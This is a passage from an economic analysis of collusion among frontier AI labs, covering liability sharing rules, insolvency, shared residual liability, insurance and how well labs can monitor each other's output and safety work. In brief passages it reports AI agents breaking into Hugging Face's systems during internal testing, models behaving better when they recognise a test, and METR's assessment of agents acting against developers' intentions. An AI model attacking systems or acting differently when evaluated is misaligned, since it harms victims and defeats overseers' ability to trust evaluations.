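Besides making collusion harder, a sharing rule changes how much labs supply when they compete. They may supply too little because they have market power, or too much because they pass harm on to rivals.

Baumann and colleagues find that if harm is proportional, market power always keeps output below the level that is best for society. In the example with harm of 30 per unit, that level is 90. Competing labs supply 82.5 under the per-capita rule and 67.5 under the market-share rule, and colluding labs supply 45. The per-capita rule is therefore better, because it offsets some of the labs' market power without making collusion any easier.

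If harm is cumulative, the better rule depends on how severe the harm is:

- **h below 1/(n − 1).** Competing labs supply too little under either rule. The per-capita rule brings output closer to the best level but makes collusion easier.
- **h above 2/(n − 1).** Competing labs supply too much under either rule. The market-share rule reduces output and makes collusion harder, so it is better on both counts.
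- **h in between.** Some mixture of the rules gives the best output under competition. Courts might still put more weight on market share to discourage collusion, at the cost of some output.

If three labs face mild cumulative harm (h = 0.4), the best total output is 86. Competing labs supply 82 under the per-capita rule and 75 under the market-share rule, while colluding labs supply 50. If the labs compete, switching to the market-share rule reduces the market's net value to society by about 1%, whereas collusion would reduce it by 17%. The switch would be worthwhile if it made collusion nine percentage points less likely, but it raises the threshold for collusion only from 0.558 to 0.571.

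With two labs, collusion can be better for society than competition. At h = 4, the best total output is 24. Colluding labs supply 20, while competing labs supply 34 under the per-capita rule. Under that rule, collusion is better whenever h is above about 2.2. Under the market-share rule, competing labs would supply 27, and collusion would be better only if h were above 5. Baumann and colleagues rule this out for three or more firms, because harm that severe would make competing firms lose money.

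### How well the result holds up

Baumann and colleagues test their result by varying the model. If firms sell identical products and compete on price, the sharing rule doesn't affect the stability of collusion, even when harm is cumulative, because a deviating firm takes the whole market and all of the liability, and retaliation drives profits to zero under either rule. If the products differ, the results are like those of the quantity model, which is probably closer to the AI market.

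When some firms stay outside the arrangement, the sharing rule still makes no difference to the stability of collusion if harm is proportional. If harm is cumulative, putting more weight on market share makes collusion harder when there are more than six firms. But with five colluding firms and one outsider, it makes collusion slightly easier, lowering the threshold from 0.909 to 0.907 in the paper's example. The outsider supplies less when it has to pay for its own share of the harm, which raises the colluding firms' profits.

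The result also holds if labs punish a deviation by flooding the market for one period. For three labs with h = 1, the threshold is 0.298 under the per-capita rule and 0.333 under the market-share rule. But when harm is cumulative, flooding does serious damage: under the per-capita rule, total output would rise from 40 under collusion to 104, and harm to the public would rise almost sevenfold, from 800 to 5,408. Each lab would lose 1,248 in that period.

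A more serious problem for the theory is that its results depend on the shape of demand. Even for proportional harm, moving to the market-share rule makes collusion harder if the price falls more and more slowly as output grows, and easier if it falls faster and faster. In the second case, the main result for cumulative harm also reverses when there are only a few firms.

This happens because the shape of demand determines how much of a cost increase competing firms can pass on to customers. In Baumann and colleagues' examples, three firms would pass on 86% in the first case and 60% in the second, compared with 75% when demand is a straight line. When firms can pass on more, their profits after retaliation recover more under the market-share rule, so they fear retaliation less. The frontier has only a few labs, and nobody knows the shape of demand for their services well enough to say which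 case applies, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for AI.

### When labs also choose how careful to be

In Baumann and colleagues' model, firms can reduce harm only by supplying less. *Should environment be a concern for competition policy* (Charreire and Langlais, 2021) uses a related model in which firms also choose how much to spend on care. The cost of care does not depend on how much a firm sells, so it resembles the cost of building a set of safety tests more than the cost of checking each answer an AI gives. Any firm's care makes the whole industry's output less harmful.

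When damages do not exceed the actual harm, the per-capita rule leads to more output and more care than the market-share rule. The two rules reward care equally at any given output, but firms produce more under the per-capita rule, so care prevents more harm and is more worthwhile.

Neither rule rewards care enough, because each of n equal firms receives only 1/n of the reduction in damages that its care produces. As more firms enter, this share shrinks and total spending on care can fall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition can also discourage safety research because each firm has less output over which to recover a large upfront cost.

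Charreire and Langlais suggest multiplying damages by the number of firms, so that each firm gains the full social value of its care. With this multiplier and the per-capita rule, the entry of new firms increases both output and care and always benefits society. Under the market-share rule, the same multiplier makes output too expensive, and beyond a certain number of firms, new entrants leave society worse off. The law may not allow damages this large. The Superfund law allows penalties of up to three times the cleanup cost, but European law generally forbids punitive damages outside competition cases.

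Liability can also affect the number of firms by making mergers more or less attractive. Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais (2024), in *Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers*, find that if customers underestimate a product's risks, firms have more reason to merge under strict liability than under negligence. If customers overestimate the risks, the two rules give similar incentives.

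Charreire and Langlais's model can be extended to collusion, which they do not study. Suppose there are three labs, a = 120, and harm is h(X)Q², where X is the labs' total spending on care and h(X) = 0.4/√(1 + X/100). Net benefit is what customers gain from the service, minus harm and spending on care.

| | Output | Care | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, per-capita rule | 80 | 164 | 1,582 | 4,660 |
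| Competition, market-share rule | 71 | 125 | 1,347 | 4,530 |
| Competition, per-capita rule, triple damages | 70 | 361 | 922 | 4,684 |
| Competition, market-share rule, triple damages | 54 | 224 | 648 | 4,150 |
| Collusion over output and care | 48 | 180 | 560 | 3,898 |
| Best for society | 91 | 554 | 1,307 | 4,930 |

Colluding labs spend more on care than competing ones that pay only for actual harm, even though they supply much less. They count everything that care saves in damages, whereas a competing lab counts only its own third. As in the race models, care attracts no customers, so labs have no reason to collude to spend less on it. Society still loses from the collusion in this example because the labs supply too little. Triple damages under the per-capita rule would produce twice as much care as collusion does, and 45% more output.

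## What AI liability law and insolvency do to these results

The liability models assume that courts make labs pay for the harm they cause and that labs can afford it. In late 2026, labs faced strict liability only in some situations, and a large enough accident would bankrupt any of them. Of these two problems, insolvency matters more for collusion because it can undermine restraint when the possible harm is large.

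### The law in late 2026

In the United States, labs mainly face negligence claims. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law, the judge-made rules on injuries, to govern frontier AI until stronger regulation arrives. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a company that tests its model by asking it to write a computer worm, then carelessly lets the worm escape. They found hardly any court decisions about general-purpose models, so it was unclear how much care courts would expect or when a lab would have to pay for a customer's misuse.

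American courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts were reluctant to add new activities to this category. Product liability is partly strict too, although most courts did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product.

Pressure for stricter rules grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argued that tort law already offered a suitable strict rule. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous, and another of its bills would classify frontier models as products, but neither is law.

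California's AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. The state laws written for frontier labs, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely mainly on disclosure duties and penalties paid to the state, so they do little to compensate victims. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

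The EU has moved further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused damage, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, such as when a company fails to disclose evidence.

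The directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to pass their own versions. By June only Hungary had done so, though ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. A substantial update after the deadline can bring an older product under the new rules.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it covers harm to people but not money that an AI agent loses. The break-in also happened during an internal test, before any sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should pay for harm at that stage.

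The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, which the centre-right opposed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product.

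Switching from negligence to strict liability would probably have little effect on collusion over output, because the two rules differ only when harm grows faster than output.

### When industry custom sets the standard of care

Negligence law has a more direct effect on collusion over safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. So if all the labs test thoroughly, one that cuts back risks damages as well as retaliation from the others.

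In the earlier two-lab illustration with B = 3 and b = 1, the labs collude on a safety level of 6, and a deviating lab drops to 4. If falling below this customary level adds 1 to that lab's expected damages, the critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If it adds 2, deviating is no longer profitable, so the labs would keep to the high standard without any threat of retaliation.

Industry custom could also protect labs that collude to spend less, since each could say it tested as much as everyone else. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case that limits this defense. A tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was common at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost.

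Suppose a court takes the same approach to two labs that collude on a safety level of 2, with B = 1 and b = 3. If the court requires a level of 4 and each lab expects to pay 1 a year for falling short, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But the court would need a way to know that 4 was reasonable, which is difficult if no lab has ever reached that level.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting labs opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight, in exchange for protection from liability when customers misuse their models. The risk of losing that protection would discourage a certified lab from falling below the standard, but the lab would also have less reason to exceed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes shielding labs and has called a liability shield "good business for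 them, bad business for the American people" (The Blaze, *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech*, 2026).

### Which lab caused the harm

Some AI harm is easy to trace to one lab. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems. A court would not need a rule for dividing those damages among labs, although it might still have to decide whether OpenAI was liable. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

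Other harm is much harder to trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The EU's presumptions mainly help people who already know which product to blame. A criminal could also use several labs' models for different parts of an attack, and a court would then have to work out how much each one contributed.

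Tort law is poorly suited to harms such as election interference or a polluted information environment, because they rarely involve physical injury or property damage. This limits how well the models of joint and cumulative harm fit AI, since nobody can successfully sue over many of the harms they describe best. A single catastrophic accident might be easier to trace to the responsible lab, but the damages could exceed what the lab can pay.

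### When a lab cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Suppose a lab can pay at most $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident each year.

| Damages from an accident | Lab pays | Lab's expected yearly bill | Victims' expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $0 |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 |
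| $200 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $400 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

The lab pays at most $50 billion in damages, so above that amount it pays nothing extra if its expansion makes an accident worse and saves nothing by limiting the harm. A containment system that cut the damage from an accident from $200 billion to $100 billion would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year without reducing what the lab expects to pay. The lab still has some reason to make accidents less likely, but halving the chance of a $200 billion accident would save it only $0.25 billion a year, a quarter of the harm prevented.

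The earlier example of three labs with a = 120, h = 1 and the per-capita rule shows how this affects collusion. Suppose the harm now comes from a single accident, with a 1% chance each year and damages of 50Q², so that expected harm is the same as before. Assume that after paying all it can, a lab finds new investors and keeps operating.

| Most that each lab can pay | Total output, colluding | Total output, competing | Expected harm, competing | Expected damages paid, competing | Critical discount factor |
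|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | 72 | 2,592 | 2,592 | 0.543 |
| 50,000 | 40 | 90 | 4,050 | 1,500 | 0.687 |
| 20,000 | 60 | 90 | 4,050 | 600 | 0.571 |

If each lab can pay only 20,000, an accident costs it that full amount whether it colludes, deviates or competes. Liability then works like a fixed cost, so the labs supply as much as they would with no liability, and the critical discount factor returns to 0.571. Switching to the market-share rule would have no effect.

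A limit of 50,000 is worse for restraint. Colluding labs can still pay for an accident, so they have a reason to hold output down to 40. But a lab that deviates would reach its limit if it had an accident, as would all three labs during retaliation, and victims would bear the rest of the harm. This makes deviating more profitable and retaliation less painful. Labs too impatient to sustain an output of 40 might still collude at 60, which needs a discount factor of only 0.571, but expected harm would then be 1,800 instead of 800.

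Whether real labs are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes $20 billion as roughly the most commercial insurance could cover. Based on 2025 finances, it concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might depend on their investors to put in more money. Both companies have since grown so much that they could probably pay $20 billion. But no lab could pay for a disaster on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Friedman 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*).

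The simple model of insolvency ignores the future profits that owners lose in a bankruptcy. That potential loss is a good reason to expect labs to try to avoid a ruinous accident, but it gives them less reason to keep one from getting bigger, because they can go bankrupt only once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also expresses doubt that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and concludes that other distortions, such as the race for market share, matter at least as much.

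### Making rivals cover the shortfall

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability" for frontier labs. If one lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier labs would have to cover the rest. State guaranty funds in the US already do something similar for insurers, paying claims when a member becomes insolvent.

Each lab would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman bases this on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which uses financial and risk measures to set each bank's contribution to deposit insurance.

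Equal shares would resemble the per-capita rule, so they might make restraint on output easier. Friedman does not draw this inference, but a small extension of the three-lab example can test it. Suppose each lab's own accidents cause expected harm of q²/2 a year beyond what it can pay, where q is its output. The part it does pay is fixed, so it doesn't affect the critical discount factor.

| Who covers the shortfall | Output per lab, colluding | Output per lab, competing | Critical discount factor |
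|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (victims bear it) | 20 | 30 | 0.571 |
| The other labs, in equal shares | 17.1 | 30 | 0.533 |
| The other labs, in proportion to output | 17.1 | 28.2 | 0.582 |

Equal shares make restraint easier in this example. When rivals expand in retaliation, a lab owes more for their accidents and cannot reduce its share. If the labs instead pay in proportion to output, a lab that expands pays a larger share, so competition is milder and restraint becomes slightly harder. If the unpaid harm rises only in proportion to output, equal shares leave the threshold at 0.571.

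Friedman's formula could have either effect. Revenue tends to rise with output, but computing power changes slowly, and a formula based on last year's figures would keep each lab's share fixed for a while, much as equal shares would. In this example, both effects are smaller than the effect of removing one lab from the market.

Shared liability would also give labs a reason to watch one another, however they divide the bill. Suppose there are five equally risky labs that can each pay $50 billion, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $200 billion accident. After an accident, the lab responsible would pay $50 billion and the other four would owe $37.5 billion each. Each lab therefore expects to pay $1.5 billion a year for its rivals' accidents. But a lab that made one rival completely safe would save only $0.375 billion a year. The other three labs would save the same amount without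 doing anything, so each lab would be tempted to leave the watching to others.

Friedman expects labs to solve this by agreeing on safety practices and audits, sharing safety tools, or forming a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders). These would be explicit agreements, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubt about their legality.

Sharing the bill could make labs more careless if they expect rivals to rescue them. The simplest safeguard is to make the others pay only after the responsible lab can pay no more. Friedman worries that this could destroy a lab that was close to an important safety breakthrough, so he also considers having rivals step in earlier and treating their payments as loans.

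Shared residual liability would still leave the largest disasters mostly uncompensated. If five labs could each pay $50 billion, together they could cover $250 billion, less than 2% of the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. The scheme also depends on courts first holding the responsible lab liable.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurers could help monitor labs by inspecting them and charging careless ones higher premiums, but they currently cover little of the relevant risk. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers are adding more exclusions for AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) consider how the availability of insurance should affect how much liability is reasonable.

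The American nuclear industry has tried both shared liability and peer inspection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry could buy, as Kierans and colleagues describe. In 1975 Congress added a layer much like shared residual liability, under which all operators contribute if an accident's costs exceed the first layer of insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that operators still did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

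That accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects plants, issues report cards and spreads good practice, relying mostly on peer pressure. It once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Operators must belong to INPO to buy insurance from the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums.

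The 1975 law had been in place for only four years when the accident happened, which is a short time to judge its effect. The accident changed public opinion and regulation at once, so it is hard to tell whether fear of another accident, pressure from regulators or insurance premiums did most to improve safety. But the history suggests that a distant chance of paying for a rival's accident may not be enough to make firms police one another.

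AI labs would probably find peer inspection harder than nuclear operators did. American electric utilities were mostly regional monopolies at the time, so an inspector from another utility rarely worked for a competitor. Labs compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival lab could learn valuable secrets. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could also rely on a federal regulator with the power to revoke licenses, and frontier labs have no such regulator in the United States. AI models also change much faster than reactors, and foreign or open-weight developers could stay outside any American scheme.

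Labs have the advantage of being few. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual. A mutual that inspected labs could raise premiums for one that cut back on testing, so its rivals would not have to retaliate by cutting their own testing. But the labs would own the mutual and could use it to agree on a low standard, as the German carmakers did in their technical meetings.

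## Whether labs can observe one another well enough

An insurer that inspected labs would relieve rivals of the job of noticing when one of them stops holding back. Most of the calculations so far assume that rivals notice immediately or within one period. Real labs learn about each other from price lists, press leaks, model releases and published tests. This information often arrives late, and some of it is misleading.

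### How long a deviation can stay hidden

Slow detection raises the critical discount factor, as the two-lab example showed for a lag of two years. If a deviation goes unnoticed for T periods, the factor rises to the T-th root of its usual value. For five labs choosing output, it rises from 0.643 to 0.802 if T = 2 and to 0.895 if T = 4. Ivaldi and colleagues get the same result when firms fix their prices for T periods at a time, because the factor depends on how long a deviating firm profits before its rivals react, whatever the cause of the delay.

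At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, five labs could sustain full restraint on output with a detection lag of up to 4.2 years. If each lab also had a 30% chance per year of losing its market position, and profits didn't grow, the longest lag would be about 11 months. At 50%, it would be under seven months. Slow detection is therefore a serious problem mainly when labs think they may lose their position before the others can retaliate.

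Detection can also depend on chance. In the earlier two-lab illustration where collusion raises safety (B = 3, b = 1), suppose that a lab that skimps has a probability q each year of setting off an alarm, such as a damning outside evaluation, and that the labs return to competing permanently after an alarm. The critical discount factor becomes 1/(1 + q), which is 0.5 if skimping always sets off an alarm, 0.67 if it does so half the time and 0.8 if it does so a quarter of the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of an alarm each year is enough to sustain collusion, so patient labs can collude even with quite poor monitoring.

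False alarms do more damage. If an alarm also goes off with probability f in a year when both labs are careful, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + q − 2f). With q at 50%, the threshold is 0.77 if f is 10% and 0.91 if f is 20%. If f is 25%, no amount of patience is enough. The problem grows with the number of labs, because one false alarm ends the restraint for everybody. If each of five careful labs has a 3% chance a year of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 14% a year.

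### Price wars that nobody's cheating caused

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter showed how firms that know they may be reacting to a false alarm can use a temporary punishment. In their model, demand fluctuates, and each firm sees the market price and its own output but not its rivals' output. A low price could mean that a rival overproduced or just that customers bought less.

When the price falls low enough, the firms compete fully for a while and then return to restraint. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and everyone knows this, so every price war is a response to bad luck. The firms still have to fight it, because if they ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished and some firm would cheat.

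Ivaldi and colleagues present a simpler version in which two firms compete on price and see only their own sales. In each period there is a chance p that demand disappears, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether this has happened or its rival has undercut it. Any period without sales sets off a price war lasting T periods. Restraint is stable if

2(1 − p)δ + (2p − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1

The table shows the shortest price war that deters cheating when δ = 0.9, and how much less profit the firms make than firms that can see each other's prices and never need a war.

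| Chance of a slump per period | Shortest price war | Share of time at war | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 17% | 15% |
| 20% | 2 periods | 29% | 25% |
| 30% | 4 periods | 55% | 48% |
| 45% | no war is long enough | – | – |

When an AI lab's sales fall, it too may struggle to tell why. A rival may be offering private discounts, or customers may have moved some of their work to a new open-weight model or cut their budgets. The same uncertainty makes price wars hard for outsiders to interpret. A sudden round of cuts could be ordinary competition, the collapse of tacit collusion, or the punishment that sustains it.

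Firms can avoid these wars by telling each other what they sold, which would be explicit collusion. *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited* (Garrod and Olczak, 2016) compares explicit and tacit collusion when firms never see their rivals' prices or sales. Sharing sales figures adds least to profits when there are two firms of equal size, because they collude fairly well without talking. It adds more when one firm is much smaller than the rest.

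This may explain why real cartels are larger than theory would suggest. Garrod and Olczak report that the median cartel had between six and ten members in several American samples, and five in European cases from 1990 to 2006. By contrast, when the European Commission intervened in mergers over tacit collusion, the merger would nearly always have left two fairly equal firms. The frontier has at least five unequal labs, so it looks more like a market where firms need to communicate to collude than one where they can do so tacitly.

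In a tacit agreement not to cut safety testing, the equivalent of a price war is a period of hurried testing. After a serious accident, other labs may not be able to tell whether the lab responsible was careless or unlucky. If they behaved like the firms in Green and Porter's model, they would all test less for a while, just when the public most wanted more testing. They might well become more careful instead. That would be better for everyone outside the industry, but labs would then have no retaliation to fear for skimping on tests.

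### Racing with a hidden model

In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, each lab sees the other's capability immediately. They also study a version in which a lab deploys each new AI model after a fixed delay L. Until then, it is hidden from the rival, earns nothing and creates no danger. Each lab paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with pacing, and races otherwise.

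A lab that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but it can't exceed full speed, so it never closes the gap. Whether secret racing is tempting depends on which of the three ranges described earlier the hazard falls in. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a lab wouldn't want to race even if its rival never responded. In the middle range, if the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag, L*.

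The earlier example had α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.7. Pacing was worth 0.400, racing against a rival that never responds 0.455, and racing against one that responds immediately 0.370. With a lag of L, secret racing is worth a weighted average of the last two, with a weight of e^(−2.2L) on 0.370. It is no better than pacing if that weight is at least

(0.455 − 0.400)/(0.455 − 0.370) ≈ 0.648

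which gives L* ≈ 0.197 (using unrounded values). The fraction has the same form as the critical discount factor in a repeated game.

L* is in the model's units of time, not years. If a unit is a decade, as before, 0.197 is about two years. The limit is very sensitive to the hazard:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| below 5% | none |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
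| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any |

The example's two-year limit assumes a slow market in which profits grow by 10% a year when both labs race. If every rate in the example, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the limit would be about ten weeks. Anthropic's recent revenue growth is closer to this faster version, but the faster version's discount rate of 300% a year is hard to believe unless a lab expects to lose its market very soon.

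The assumption that a hidden model does nothing until its release is also doubtful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A lab can also use a hidden model to speed up its own research. The risks make secret racing less attractive than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while the faster research makes it more attractive, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

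### Waiting to see who stops

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that labs cannot restart once they have stopped and that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Labs therefore need to observe a rival's restraint rather than a breach of it. A lab that hears nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news has not yet arrived.

Stopping first is unattractive when a rival is slow to learn of it. The lab that stops falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival finds out and stops too. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, although there are still equilibria in which both labs stop.

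Fifteen units is a very long delay in that example, since a race lasts only one unit on average before it ends in disaster. The limit is so high because a safe future is worth 10 per unit of current profit, compared with about 1.2 for racing. At a delay of 15 units, the chance that the rival of the lab that stops first hears in time is only about 5% after discounting, but that is just enough to make stopping worth as much as racing. Doubling the discount rate would halve the limit to 7.5 units. A higher hazard or fiercer rivalry would raise the limit, because both make an endless race less valuable.

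Below the limit, both labs always stop eventually, but each holds out because it would like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that with fast enough monitoring, the expected delay is at most roughly proportional to the time it takes one lab to learn that the other has stopped. The advantage of stopping second ends as soon as the rival's stop becomes known, so a lab would not hold out for long to gain it.

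Faster news can nevertheless make things worse when labs barely trust each other. Suppose that each lab puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%. In the paper's example, the outcome then depends on the average delay as follows:

| Average delay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| more than about 2.3 units | willing labs either stop at once or race forever |
| about 0.6 to 2.3 units | every lab races until disaster |
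| less than about 0.6 units | willing labs mostly stop |

When news of whether a rival has stopped travels slowly, a willing lab might as well stop on the date it expects the rival to stop, because waiting for proof would expose it to danger for too long. Faster news makes waiting for proof less dangerous, so each lab prefers to wait and the joint stop fails. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still. Even instant news does not help if the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 5%.

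This perverse case arises only under a narrow range of beliefs and requires labs to settle on a common stopping date without talking, so it is a weak reason to avoid monitoring. But it suggests that a moderately fast inspection scheme would achieve little among labs that each believe the other will never stop.

### What labs can see now

The table lists the main signals available to rivals in late 2026. The delays are rough.

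| | Signal | What it shows | Delay | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | List prices | What ordinary customers pay | Hours | Private discounts, usage resets |
| | Model releases | What customers can buy | None | No guide to volume |
| | Usage and revenue reports | Roughly how much a lab sells | Weeks to months | Leaks; revenue mixes price and volume |
| | Satellite images and power estimates | Data centers, often before they open | Weeks | Unclear who will use them, or for what |
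| Safety | System cards (a lab's own reports on a model) | Tests the lab says it ran | Until release | The lab chooses what to include |
| | Outside evaluations | Dangerous behavior, some safeguards | Weeks to months | Limited scope; models may recognize a test |
| | Cross-lab tests | How a rival's model behaves | Usually after release | Shows results, not effort |
| Pace | Benchmarks | Capability of released models | Until release | Tuning to the test, margins of error |
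| | Labs' disclosures about internal models | Progress before release | Up to the lab | Selective and hard to compare |

Output is the easiest of the three to observe. List prices are public, and although large customers negotiate discounts in private, some will mention one lab's offer when bargaining with another. Sales volume is harder to observe because rivals can't infer it from revenue alone. A lab that earns $10 billion could be selling a quadrillion tokens at $10 per million or two quadrillion at $5 per million.

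In a simple market with steady demand, a lab that knows the price and its own sales can work out its rivals' total sales. This total is enough to identify a deviating lab when there are two labs, but not when there are five. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that deviations are much easier to trace with figures for individual firms than with industry totals.

Satellite images make it harder for a lab to deviate from tacit collusion by building capacity. A large data center takes a long time to build, and its shell, cooling equipment and power supply are visible from above before it serves customers. A rival can start building in response before the deviation has paid off. But a cloud company may own the site and rent it to several labs, and satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering questions. A lab can also increase output without new buildings by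 making its software more efficient.

Safety work is much harder to observe. A short system card could mean that a lab tested less or found less to report. Labs can test a rival's model themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with each other's released models in 2025, but good results may come from luck or a harmless model rather than careful work.

Outside evaluators see more, though they publish irregularly. *Featured Research* from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, lists six pieces of work done with labs between late October 2025 and late August 2026. Four concern Anthropic alone, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report for February appeared on 8 May. A lab checking whether its rivals were still testing thoroughly would learn a fair amount about Anthropic but little about the others.

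Most outside tests have also come too late to show how fast a lab is developing its models. Apollo Research says that, until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught July's attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. They can also miss how well a company monitors its models, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument, but its point about timing still holds.

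Public benchmarks come too late as well, because they cover only released models. OpenAI's record of its models' perplexity is a more direct signal because it tracks progress over time. If every lab published one, each could check whether the others had sped up. The labs would have to use the same text and the same way of counting, and an outsider would have to confirm that each record included the lab's unreleased models. Even then, a lab could make a model much more useful through later training that barely changes its perplexity.

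### METR's pilot

In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the labs might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Meyers's *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings* describes it as the first time leading AI companies had opened their internal systems, most capable models and private operating data to an outside assessment of agent risk. None of the four companies had the right to approve the conclusions. According to Meyers, the main finding was that the systems METR assessed could not seize control.

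METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misaligned AI, periodically examining a whole company is much more promising than testing a single model at release. Periodic reviews are also better for sustaining restraint, because a lab cannot avoid a scheduled review by delaying a release. The detection lag is then at most the time between reviews plus the time needed to write up the findings.

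The pilot covered February and March and appeared on 19 May, so its information was about seven to fifteen weeks old. That is well within the two-year limit in the slow version of Fudenberg and Koh's example. In the fast version, the limit is ten weeks, and some of the information would be older than that even if each review started as soon as the last one ended. With one review a year, a deviation could stay hidden for more than 12 months.

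A larger problem is that the pilot measured the risk from a lab's models, not the lab's restraint. A lab could halve its safety staff and get the same verdict if its models were still too weak to take control. It could also double its pace without changing the verdict until its models became dangerous. Rivals could retaliate against either move only if reports also described what the lab was doing.

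### What evaluators inside a lab can see

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab instead of receiving a model from it, could fill this gap. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten or remove the delay before rivals discover a lab's internal progress. Anthropic announced in October that it had let six METR employees in, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November.

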